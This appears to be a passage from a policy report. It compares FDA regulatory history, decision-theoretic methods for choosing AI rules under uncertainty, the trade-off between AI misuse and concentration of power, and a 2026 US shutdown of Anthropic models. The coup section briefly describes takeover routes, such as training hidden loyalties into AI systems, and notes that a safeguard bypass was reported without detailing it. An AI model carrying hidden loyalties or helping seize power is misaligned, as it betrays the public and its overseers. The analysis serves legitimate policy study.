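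In 1992 the FDA formalised accelerated approval, which let it approve a drug on a surrogate measure, such as a change in the number of immune cells that HIV destroys, if the measure was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company had to promise further studies. Activists soon saw a drawback to early access. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers* recalls that 16,000 people received the drug ddI outside a controlled trial from 1989. The group, itself founded by AIDS activists, thinks a much larger trial would have shown whether the drug helped within six months instead of three years. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a former campaigner similarly argues that access alone could not save patients, who also needed rigorous evidence that the drugs worked.

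Promises of later studies are also hard to enforce. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, searched FDA's warning letters from 2012 onwards and found only one about a company failing to study a drug after approval as required. FDA replied that it first gives companies a chance to correct such failures voluntarily.

The other reform of 1992 was the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. In the late 1980s FDA took a median of 29 months to decide on an application, and said it had too few reviewers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008), the drug industry had long opposed paying fees but accepted them in exchange for deadlines. FDA would use the money mainly to hire reviewers. By 1997 it was to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications, for drugs that promised a major advance,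 within six. The Research Service writes that FDA had wanted fees for decades, but Woodcock and Junod, in a history published by FDA, recount that the agency was still raising doubts about them in 1983.

Review times fell quickly, and by 2006 the median was 13 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs. But the new law was as one-sided as the old one. Until 2002 the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, and from then on it could only for the first three years after approval.

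### When a correction causes the opposite error

In 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a widely used painkiller, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress responded in 2007 with a law that strengthened the FDA's powers over drugs already on the market, including its power to require new studies and label changes. The law also removed the three-year limit on monitoring and added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years.

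Relias Media's *News Briefs* lists Vioxx among the drugs that the FDA approved right at the deadline. One case isn't enough to show that the deadline caused the mistake, but Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, looked for a general pattern.

The first analysis covered the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the deadlines began, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had dropped almost twelvefold. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

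They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest of the 337 drugs in their sample, all submitted between 1993 and 2006. They adjusted for the year, the disease, priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. Drugs in the deadline group had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American label. They had 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, though withdrawals are rare and this figure must rest on a small number of drugs.

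According to Carpenter and colleagues, the pattern arose because some failures are more visible than others, which had also once made the FDA slow. Everyone could see a missed deadline, which put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, while a poor decision might not be discovered for years. The researchers suspect that reviewers cut short the final discussions about warnings and safe use.

Carpenter had published a related study with two other colleagues in 2008, and FDA disputed it at once. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and an FDA official said the agency approved the great majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and possibly unusual comparison group for either study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later found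 errors in the 2012 data. When they corrected these and adjusted for more factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant.

Evidence from other countries makes a link between haste and harm more plausible. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators granted 18.64% of them in December, more than twice the share of an average month, although no law set a December deadline. Drugs approved in such rushes had more reports of serious side effects, and Cohen and colleagues estimated that these approvals led to 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, and they note that a hasty review could do more good than harm if regulators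 are usually too cautious.

The 1992 deadlines probably made some decisions worse, but no one knows whether they caused more deaths than faster approval prevented. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that other methods might balance speed and care better than strict deadlines, but he did not propose abolishing them.

### The case for stable rules

A rule can last without being locked in. The requirement to prove that a drug works has survived since 1962, and some activists who fought the FDA over delays came to value it. Stability is also useful. Human trials usually take five to ten years and about 90% of the drugs that enter them fail, so a company has less reason to start if the standard of proof may change halfway through. Similarly, a developer has less reason to build a secure computing centre for AI if the rules may change partway through the project.

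Reacting to every alarm can be worse than keeping a mediocre rule. Suppose a fixed rule causes 3 units of harm a year whichever danger is greater. A rule aimed at the right danger causes 1 unit, and a rule aimed at the wrong one causes 6. If officials follow each alarm and the alarms are right 60% of the time, the average harm is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 units, the same as under the fixed rule. If changing the rules adds another unit of harm a year, the alarms must be right more than 80% of the time for following them to do less harm than the fixed rule.

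This is a strong argument against acting quickly on weak evidence, but a weaker one against revising rules at all. Companies can plan around a change if they know when it may come and what evidence will decide it. Congress has corrected parts of the user-fee system while keeping it predictable for the industry. It has renewed the user-fee law six times at five-year intervals, each time with strong bipartisan support, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a summary by the biotechnology industry's trade association. The 1997 renewal led to a shorter deadline for standard drugs, and the next two added money for safety.

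### Remedies for one-sided institutions

If an agency neglects one kind of error because its mandate omits it, legislators can write both kinds into the mandate. Central banks offer a clear example. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2% and treats inflation below the target as seriously as inflation above it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do. Governors had to write such letters in 2015, when inflation was near zero, and in 2022, when it was around 10%.

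A symmetric inflation target works partly because one monthly figure shows whether inflation is too high or too low. Drug regulators have no such figure, since they can count reported injuries but can only estimate how many people die because of delays. AI regulators would find it even harder to compare a cyberattack with a company's excessive power. A symmetric target also doesn't guarantee that regulators can correct both errors equally well. Central banks can raise interest rates as far as they like but can't cut them far below zero, so they find very low inflation harder to correct.

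In 1997 Congress wrote both prompt review and the protection of patients into the FDA's mission. But only the review deadlines had numbers and money attached, and these probably influenced reviewers more than the mission did. For AI, a mandate that named both misuse and concentration would at least oblige an agency to explain how it had weighed them, much as the governor's letter does. If the mandate named only one of them, the agency would have little reason to notice harm from the other.

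Publishing measures of both errors would help equalise the blame. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports* track how well the agency meets its review goals. No comparable official figure exists for the harm from drugs that arrive late, but Wardell's comparison with Britain suggests estimating it by listing treatments available elsewhere and studying what happened to the patients who received them. Measures can distort behaviour, as the December rush suggests, so an agency should also follow the results of its decisions for several years. Even then, a regulator will tend to respond to a danger it can count every week over one it can only estimate every decade.

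Legislators can also let more than one body start a revision. The FDA's critics failed in 1973 partly because the Senate subcommittee and the agency were defending the same policy. A second body helps only if it has different incentives, for instance if it must hear from patients waiting for treatment as well as patients injured by drugs. For AI, it might hear from victims of misuse and from researchers who have lost access to a model. One risk is that well-funded companies will file most of the petitions. To limit that risk, legislators could let the body open a review but not decide it, and have it apply the same standard of evidence to requests for tighter and looser rules.

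The people who evaluate a rule should not be those who wrote or administer it. At the 1973 hearings, the FDA said that the benefits of its system far outweighed the risks, without measuring either. An outside evaluator is less likely to defend old decisions but can make other mistakes. Peltzman attributed too much to the law, and Schick and colleagues found errors in the data on deadlines. Access to the data made those errors possible to find, so an evaluator should publish its data and methods wherever confidentiality allows and give the agency a chance to reply. An outside evaluator would do less to correct an AI rule if it relied on AI companies or the security services for all its evidence, since either might withhold anything that weakened its case.

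## How to compare rules when the direction of risk is unknown

The government has to choose a rule before anyone can measure how it performs, and perhaps without knowing whether misuse or concentration will be the larger danger. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has several methods for this situation. They need different information and can favour different rules, so it helps to try them all on one example.

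### Three rules and two possible worlds

Suppose a government is deciding what developers may do with the weights of their most capable models. It can ban open release, permit it, or require developers to test each model and release it in stages, first to selected outsiders and then, if no serious danger appears, to everyone. Either misuse or concentration then turns out to be the larger danger. The losses below are invented, and their units are meant to cover all the harm the government cares about.

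| Rule | Loss if misuse dominates | Loss if concentration dominates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban open release | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Permit open release | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Test and stage | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The ban still leaves a loss of 10 from misuse, because attackers can use stolen or foreign models. Permitting open release leaves a loss of 10 from concentration, because few organisations own enough hardware to make full use of the weights. Testing and staging lets some dangerous models through and delays some useful ones, so it is second best in both worlds, though not far behind the best rule in either.

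One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that almost all researchers agree on discarding dominated options, but that no single method is best for choosing among the rest. None of these three rules dominates another, so the government needs a further principle to choose among them.

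### Expected loss

The most familiar principle is to weight each loss by its probability and choose the rule with the smallest total. If p is the probability that misuse dominates, the expected losses are:

- Ban: 10p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 80p
- Permit: 100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p
- Test and stage: 30p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 5p

The staged rule has the lowest expected loss when p is between 15/85 (about 0.18) and 65/85 (about 0.76). Permitting is best below that range, and the ban is best above it. Two officials who put the probability at 20% and 75% should therefore choose the same rule, despite their sharp disagreement about the probability. An official who puts it at 90% should prefer the ban, which has an expected loss of 18, compared with 29.5 for staging.

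Estimating p is harder here than when a company uses the same arithmetic to set a classifier's threshold, because the company can sample requests and count the dangerous ones, while nobody can sample futures in which AI has or hasn't concentrated power. But a government may only need some confidence that p lies between 0.18 and 0.76.

That range, and therefore the case for staging, depends largely on how well the tests work. Suppose they miss more of the dangerous models, so that the staged rule's loss if misuse dominates is 60 instead of 30. Staging is then best only when p is between about 0.27 and 0.57. If the loss is above about 83, staging is never the best choice, because it does worse than both the ban and open release even near p = 0.47, where those two have equal expected losses.

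### Minimax regret

A government that can't agree on any probability could instead compare rules by their regret, which is the loss under the chosen rule minus the loss under the best rule for the world that came about. If concentration dominates, for example, the ban has a loss of 90 and open release has a loss of 10, so the ban's regret is 80. Minimax regret, an approach that goes back to Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, means choosing the rule whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, this is the staged rule, with a largest regret of 20.

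An older and simpler rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst loss. It also selects staging here, but it can give too much weight to harm that none of the options would prevent. Suppose misuse does 200 units of extra damage whatever the government decides. The losses in that world become 210 for the ban, 300 for open release and 230 for staging. The ban now has the smallest worst loss, even though the government's choice affects as much harm as before. The regrets have not changed, so minimax regret still selects staging. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that combine the climate and the economy, similarly says that decisions based on the worst outcome are often too conservative.

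Minimising regret does not always lead to a compromise. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derives candidate policies from 100 climate-economy models assembled from published work, then measures each policy's regret across a range of scenarios. As the title indicates, this approach favoured faster cuts in emissions.

Savage lost confidence in minimax rules. The preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) lists them among "ill-founded" devices, and the book has a chapter of objections to them. One objection is that the minimax rule "does not generate a simple ordering", which means that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others ranks first.

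This can happen in the example if poor tests raise the staged rule's loss under misuse from 30 to 85. Its largest regret is then 75, still below the ban's 80. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, a ban on all public access to advanced models, even through the developers' own websites. Its loss is 0 if misuse dominates and 200 if concentration does. No sensible government would adopt it on these numbers, but it lowers the best achievable loss under misuse from 10 to 0. The staged rule's largest regret rises to 85 while the ban's stays at 80, so the ban now ranks first. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding an extreme proposal to the list. With the original loss of 30, this would not work, because the staged rule's largest regret would be only 30. Anyone using the method should check that the result holds when options are added or removed. Expected loss does not have this problem, since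 each rule's total depends only on its own losses.

Both methods also depend on how the government compares two different kinds of harm. Minimax regret would select open release if the government counted every loss from concentration more than six times as heavily as the table does, and the ban if it counted every loss from misuse more than four times as heavily. So a government can avoid stating a probability, but it must still judge how many cyberattacks are as bad as a lasting loss of political freedom. It should publish that judgment so that critics can try others.

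### Searching for futures in which a rule fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for problems in which experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They then look for what distinguishes the futures where it fails from those where it does well, change the plan, and repeat the process. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions for such problems can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

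An early study by David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus a subsidy for low-carbon technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they selected 1,611 varied futures consistent with the economic record since 1950. The tax alone did better when climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. Otherwise the combination did better. A computer search for plausible futures that contradicted this conclusion found none. A government official could use such a result without believing any particular forecast, by asking whether the conditions that favour the tax alone seem likely.

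A small version of the method works for the AI example. Let m be the share of dangerous capabilities that the tests miss, and d the share of useful access that people lose through delays and refusals. If misuse dominates, let the staged rule's loss be 10 + 90m, which rises from the ban's loss at m = 0 to open release's loss at m = 100%. If concentration dominates, let it be 10 + 80d. The original losses of 30 and 25 correspond to m of about 22% and d of about 19%. A rule counts as failing if its regret exceeds 40. Combining every value of m and d from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten points, with each of the two dominant risks gives 242 futures.

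Each of the three rules fails in 121 of the futures. The ban fails whenever concentration dominates, and open release fails whenever misuse does. The staged rule fails in two kinds of future: misuse dominates and the tests miss more than 44% of dangerous capabilities, or concentration dominates and people lose more than half of their useful access. Officials may not learn for years which danger is greater, but they can start measuring the tests' miss rate and the loss of access within months. The staged rule is therefore safer despite the equal count, provided officials take these measurements and are willing to act on the results.

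The count is also easy to slant through the choice of futures. An analyst who considers values above 50% unrealistic could drop them, leaving 72 futures. The staged rule would then fail in only 6, while each of the other rules would still fail in 36. The analyst might be right about those values, but dropping them would have decided the result. Opponents of a rule should therefore be able to add their own futures, and analysts should report the conditions under which each rule fails as well as the count.

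Few people have applied these methods to AI policy. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, proposed doing so. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for the safety policies that AI companies publish. Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans stating what they would do in each scenario, at what threshold and with what resources. An independent panel with rotating membership would choose the scenarios, which would offer some protection against a biased selection. Mengesha does not calculate how any particular rule would perform.

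*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) applies a related idea on a smaller scale, testing universities' written AI policies against scenarios that become harder in three steps. First a person keeps substantive control of the AI system, then the person delegates a limited task and reviews the output, and finally the system acts on standing authority with little review. A policy's "breakpoint" is the first step that it clearly fails to cover. A government could examine a draft law this way in a few weeks, without a computer model. But to test for a reversal of risk, it would also need scenarios that become steadily safer, which would show where the law starts restricting things for no good reason.

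### Planning when to switch

Finding out when a rule would fail is more useful if the government has already decided what to do next. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning this, illustrated with water management in the Netherlands. A planner defines success, then estimates the conditions under which each possible measure would stop achieving it. These conditions are the measure's "adaptation tipping point", and the time when they arise is its "sell-by date". The planner then draws a diagram like a metro map, in which each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and stations show where the government could switch to another measure.

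Officials monitor signposts, which are facts that indicate whether the plan is still working, to know when to transfer. A trigger tied to a signpost has to come before the tipping point because changes take time. In the AI example, the staged rule reaches its tipping point when the tests miss 44% of dangerous capabilities. If the miss rate is rising by two points a month and the government needs six months to impose a ban, the trigger can be no higher than 32%. A second trigger, tied to lost access, would start a move towards open release.

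For the Dutch case, Haasnoot and colleagues defined success as a century without floods, with water shortages at most once in ten years and no harm to nature. In their scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres, and the population of 16 million fell to as few as 12 million or grew to as many as 24 million. They estimated that existing policy would suffice for about 30 years and that modest improvements could add another ten. The map also showed that if the government built large pumps to hold a major lake at its present level, it could no longer raise the lake to store more fresh water. They stressed that the exercise used many simplifying assumptions.

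AI policymakers have much less time to switch policies than the Dutch planners had. If rivals match a model like Mythos within a year, as Anthropic expected, a trigger that starts a two-year legislative process would be nearly useless. The direction of the risk is also less certain for AI. The Dutch planners disagreed about how far the sea would rise, but none of their scenarios had it falling.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a similar approach for ministries, courts and regulators, meant to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier recommends triggers that automatically impose stricter access controls, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. This is likely to produce a one-way rule, because all of these triggers tighten the rules, while loosening would have to wait for the regular reviews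 Xavier also suggests, perhaps every three or six months.

There is little evidence about whether pathway planning leads to better policy. Haasnoot and colleagues, quoting an earlier work on planning, note that following one plan over time proves nothing about the method unless a competing plan runs in parallel. A country almost never runs two national water policies at once, and it would find it just as hard to compare two AI policies this way.

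### Learning and the cost of switching

So far the government has chosen a rule only once. Suppose instead that there are two periods of equal length, with the losses in the first table applying in each, and that each danger has a 50% chance of dominating. After the first period, the government learns which danger dominates and can switch to the best rule, but switching adds 10 to its losses.

If the government starts with the ban and misuse dominates, it keeps the ban and loses 10 in each period, or 20 in total. If concentration dominates, it loses 90 in the first period, 10 by switching to open release, and 10 in the second period, or 110 in total. The average is 65. The same calculation gives an average of 70 for starting with open release and 47.5 for starting with staging. If the government could never change its first choice, the averages would be 100, 110 and 55.

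Learning helps the two extreme rules most because they have the worst possible outcomes. It therefore narrows the range of probabilities in which staging is the best starting rule from 0.18–0.76 to about 0.26–0.68. A government that can easily revise its rules has less need to start with a compromise like staging.

A high switching cost has the opposite effect. Moving from staging to the best rule saves only 15 or 20 units in the second period, so the government would keep the staged rule, whatever it learned, if the switching cost were above 20. It would still abandon a mistaken ban at any switching cost below 80. In practice, the periods are unlikely to be equally long. A long first period, such as the 23 years of the American cap on doctors' training places, gives a mistaken first choice more time to do harm.

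### Option value and what cannot be undone

Published weights cannot be recalled, which seems to favour waiting. The classic argument for waiting comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from Claude Henry, who published a similar result that year. Suppose a government is deciding whether to develop a stretch of wild land. If it preserves the land now, it can still develop it later, but it can't undo development. Preserving the land therefore has extra value, because the government can still act on anything it may learn in the meantime. This holds even if the government is indifferent to risk. The OECD describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

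The argument applies directly to open weights. In the two-period example, a government that started with open release and learned that misuse dominated could switch to a ban, which would add 10 to its losses but avoid 90. If the published weights stay in circulation, it loses that net saving of 80. Misuse dominates half the time, so the average loss from starting with open release rises by 40, from 70 to 110. The average loss from starting with a ban stays at 65, so waiting looks far better.

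But concentrated power may not be reversible either. Suppose a ban leaves two companies with the only advanced models, and they use their money and influence to keep it in force. If the government then learns that concentration dominates, it can't get the ban repealed, and loses 90 in the second period as well. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more generally that early AI policies can set a course that is hard for later regulation to correct. The table gives the average loss over both periods for each starting rule. It assumes that irreversible harms carry over in full, including the smaller ones under the staged rule.

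| What cannot be undone | Start with ban | Start with open release | Start with staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 70 | 47.5 |
| Publication of weights | 65 | 110 | 52.5 |
| Concentration of power | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 110 | 55 |

The ban is much better than open release if only the publication of weights is permanent, and much worse if only the concentration of power is. If both are permanent, the proportional difference between the rules is as small as when the government chose only once. Someone who mentions just one kind of irreversibility has therefore assumed most of the conclusion. The comparison depends on how permanent each one is. Old weights become somewhat less dangerous as defences improve, though a weapon built with them may not. Governments have sometimes undone private power, as when the United States broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, but a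 government that has used AI to entrench itself would be much harder to remove.

Climate policy has the same problem. Money spent on a power station is hard to recover, which is a reason to wait, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to act. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that under realistic assumptions the reason to act usually outweighs the reason to wait, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon. Economists could reach that answer because they had estimates of both effects, but nobody has comparable estimates for published weights and entrenched power.

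The case for waiting also assumes that the government learns something while it waits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. With AI, much of the information may come from using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model regulation with learning from both time and use. If a ban prevented the government in the example from learning anything, the government would keep the ban in both worlds, and its average loss would be 100 instead of 65.

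A limited trial can provide information without a full commitment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses companies that can adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. A company pays for a pilot, but it learns how to use the technology and can still abandon the idea. The paper also cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a decision made in steps is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision still to make. A staged release meets these conditions while the developer keeps the model on its own computers and gives selected outsiders access. Once it gives even a few of them the weights, any one of them could leak a copy, and the government may have no decision left to make.

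Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning to American national strategy. They want the United States to give priority to avoiding disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many long-term options as possible, rather than race towards artificial general intelligence or restrict progress towards it. Keeping options open is sensible when they are compatible, but publishing model weights and keeping them secret are not, so somebody has to decide which option to give up first.

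### When the compromise is the worst choice

Staging does well in the example partly because its losses lie between those of the other rules. Those intermediate losses are reasonable if halving the number of dangerous releases roughly halves the damage. But a single published model may give every attacker what they need. If the tests are sure to miss at least one such model, the staged rule's loss under misuse is 100, the same as under open release. Open release then dominates staging, because it is no worse if misuse is the larger danger and better if concentration is.

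The harm from concentrated power may also have a threshold. If a delay of a few months gives the leading companies a permanent advantage, staging could concentrate power as harmfully as a ban. Its losses would then be 100 and 90, the worst results of the other two rules.

Even the original loss of 30 could be an average of outcomes on either side of a threshold. Suppose that, if misuse dominates, there is a 7 in 9 chance that the tests catch every dangerous model, for a loss of 10, and a 2 in 9 chance that one gets through, for a loss of 100. The average is still 30, so expected loss favours staging at the same probabilities as before. But under minimax regret, regret is calculated separately for each possibility. If one model gets through, the staged rule's regret is 90, which is more than the ban's largest regret of 80, so minimax regret now selects the ban.

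Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can also make people less careful. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which a group had to contribute enough money to prevent a disaster. When participants didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. AI developers may likewise spend too little on precautions if none of them knows which release would be dangerous, or whether its competitors will hold back. Before a government adopts a staged rule, it should find out whether the harm it fears builds up with each release or arrives with the first bad one.

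## Concentration of power against the spread of dangerous capabilities

Both sides of the dispute over who should hold advanced AI fear a harm that could happen all at once. People who want to restrict access fear the first group that can kill millions with few resources, while people who want to spread access fear the first group that can take over a country and keep control permanently. Measures against either danger tend to increase the other. The US export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026 are an example.

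### The case for restriction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the basic argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by imagining that anyone could build a nuclear weapon from common materials. Even if almost everyone chose not to, someone among billions of people would. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make some capability like this available, and that it will then almost certainly devastate civilisation unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other.

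Suppose each holder of such a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 1% with 10 holders and above 99.99% with 10,000. Better defences would lower these figures, but a government that keeps the number of holders small doesn't have to rely on those defences.

AI could supply the skill that most would-be attackers lack. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how researchers at a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic. Such a list removes one obstacle to an attack, though someone would still have to make and deliver the poison.

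Training also gets cheaper. If a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $4 million in five years. A government can watch the few companies that spend a billion dollars on computing, but it would have to inspect a large part of the ordinary economy to watch everyone who can spend $4 million. Supporters of early restriction therefore argue that it is also less intrusive than later restriction.

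*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a programme modelled on nuclear policy to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. Governments would track advanced chips as they track uranium, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards in the models. States would also deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. This deterrence is a defence against one state gaining too much power over others, but it doesn't address concentration of power within a state.

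If costs keep falling, restriction only delays the spread of dangerous capabilities, and the delay helps only if people use it to build defences. Optimists expect screening of DNA orders, faster vaccines and automatic software repair to keep up with the threats. Pessimists reply that attackers can pick whatever the defenders neglected, or release two pandemics at once. They conclude that somebody must permanently keep the most destructive tools from everyone else, which raises the opposite fear of concentrated power.

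### The case for dispersal

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Soldiers, police officers and clerks can refuse, leak or work slowly, and anyone planning to seize power has to worry that enough of them will. If AI systems can do their jobs, this check on seizing power disappears.

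*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways AI could help someone seize power. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to the strongest models and use them to outplan and outhack everyone who might resist.

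Public access offers limited protection against the third route, because letting people use last year's model does little to offset a group with this year's. People who fear concentration therefore want several independent organisations developing the most advanced AI. They also argue that a single project is a single point of failure, because one theft or one disloyal director could compromise it.

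Spreading AI development across more projects reduces the risk of someone seizing power only if rivals with similar systems would notice an attempt and be able to block it. Suppose each of three projects has an independent 5% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power. The chance of success is about 1 in 8,000 if it takes control of all three projects, but about 14% if any one is enough, which is nearly three times the risk from a single project.

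One reply is that a monopoly on force might be tolerable. AI could create so much wealth that a few slightly generous people among those in control could give everyone else a good life. That might be true, but the public would depend on their goodwill and could not replace them. A better objection is that nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so the argument against concentrating power rests on forecasts. Concern about AI weapons that kill millions also rests on forecasts, although models like Mythos have already demonstrated real hacking skills.

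### One Western project or several

Some proposals would combine Western efforts into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined how this would affect racing, security and power.

A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps by less than it seems. Teams inside one project can compete too, and regulation could slow companies that stay separate. Rivals also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research. The effect on racing with China could go either way. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage, but bureaucracy could slow the project and China might respond with a merger of its own.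 If the project was created to beat China, politicians would also find it harder to stop when they should.

It is also unclear whether a merger would improve security. There would be fewer systems to protect and more government help, but the merged project would be a more valuable target, and thieves might attack earlier. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would probably stop less capable thieves from stealing model weights. They are less sure it would stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

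Having a single project has a fairly clear effect only on concentration of power, which it would increase. The project would have no competitor able to expose its misconduct and less commercial reason to sell its best systems. It would also be closer to the government, since there is only one president to deal with. To limit its power, its designers could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or bar it from lobbying and from funding media companies. But the project would provide access only as long as the policy lasted, because no competitors would force it to.

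Davidson and Hadshar say it is "very unclear" whether the merger would be good or bad overall. Two of the three effects could go either way, and even with good estimates someone would have to weigh, for example, a better chance of beating China against a higher risk of dictatorship at home. Their tentative view is that a single project would be worse because of the power it would hold. That view depends on their belief that governments can secure several projects well enough, and on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) is below 10%. They had not modelled the comparison. Someone who thinks that several companies can't protect their model weights from theft could accept the rest of their analysis and still favour the merger.

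Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three main arrangements for handling the same uncertainty at the international level. Under the first, non-proliferation, states that have the technology keep it from others and agree on norms for its use. Nuclear weapons provide a strong precedent, but advanced AI may be harder to contain, and the states that already have it keep their power. The second, verified limits on development, would bind the great powers as well. However, a cyber weapon, unlike a missile, loses most of its value once an inspector has listed it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The third, an international monopoly, would need less intrusive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty.

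They think it is too soon to choose, and recommend looking for steps that would help under all three. They also point out that AI's supply chain has several chokepoints. Keeping a reliable record of who owns large numbers of advanced chips seems to be one step that would help in every case, because exporters, treaty inspectors and an international monopoly would all need it. If a single government kept the record, it would also know whom it could pressure, so there is a case for sharing it.

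### The shutdown of June 2026

The government's trust in Anthropic was damaged before the company released Fable 5 on June 9. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls then, but held off when Anthropic ended the telecommunications company's access.

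On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials during a call about something else that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials. At about 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners.

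At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order reached much further, covering British hospitals and Japanese banks as well. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

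The order's legal basis was uncertain. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that a user receives only the model's answers, never its weights, and that the export rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the order at least legally plausible. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators doubted the existing law covered it.

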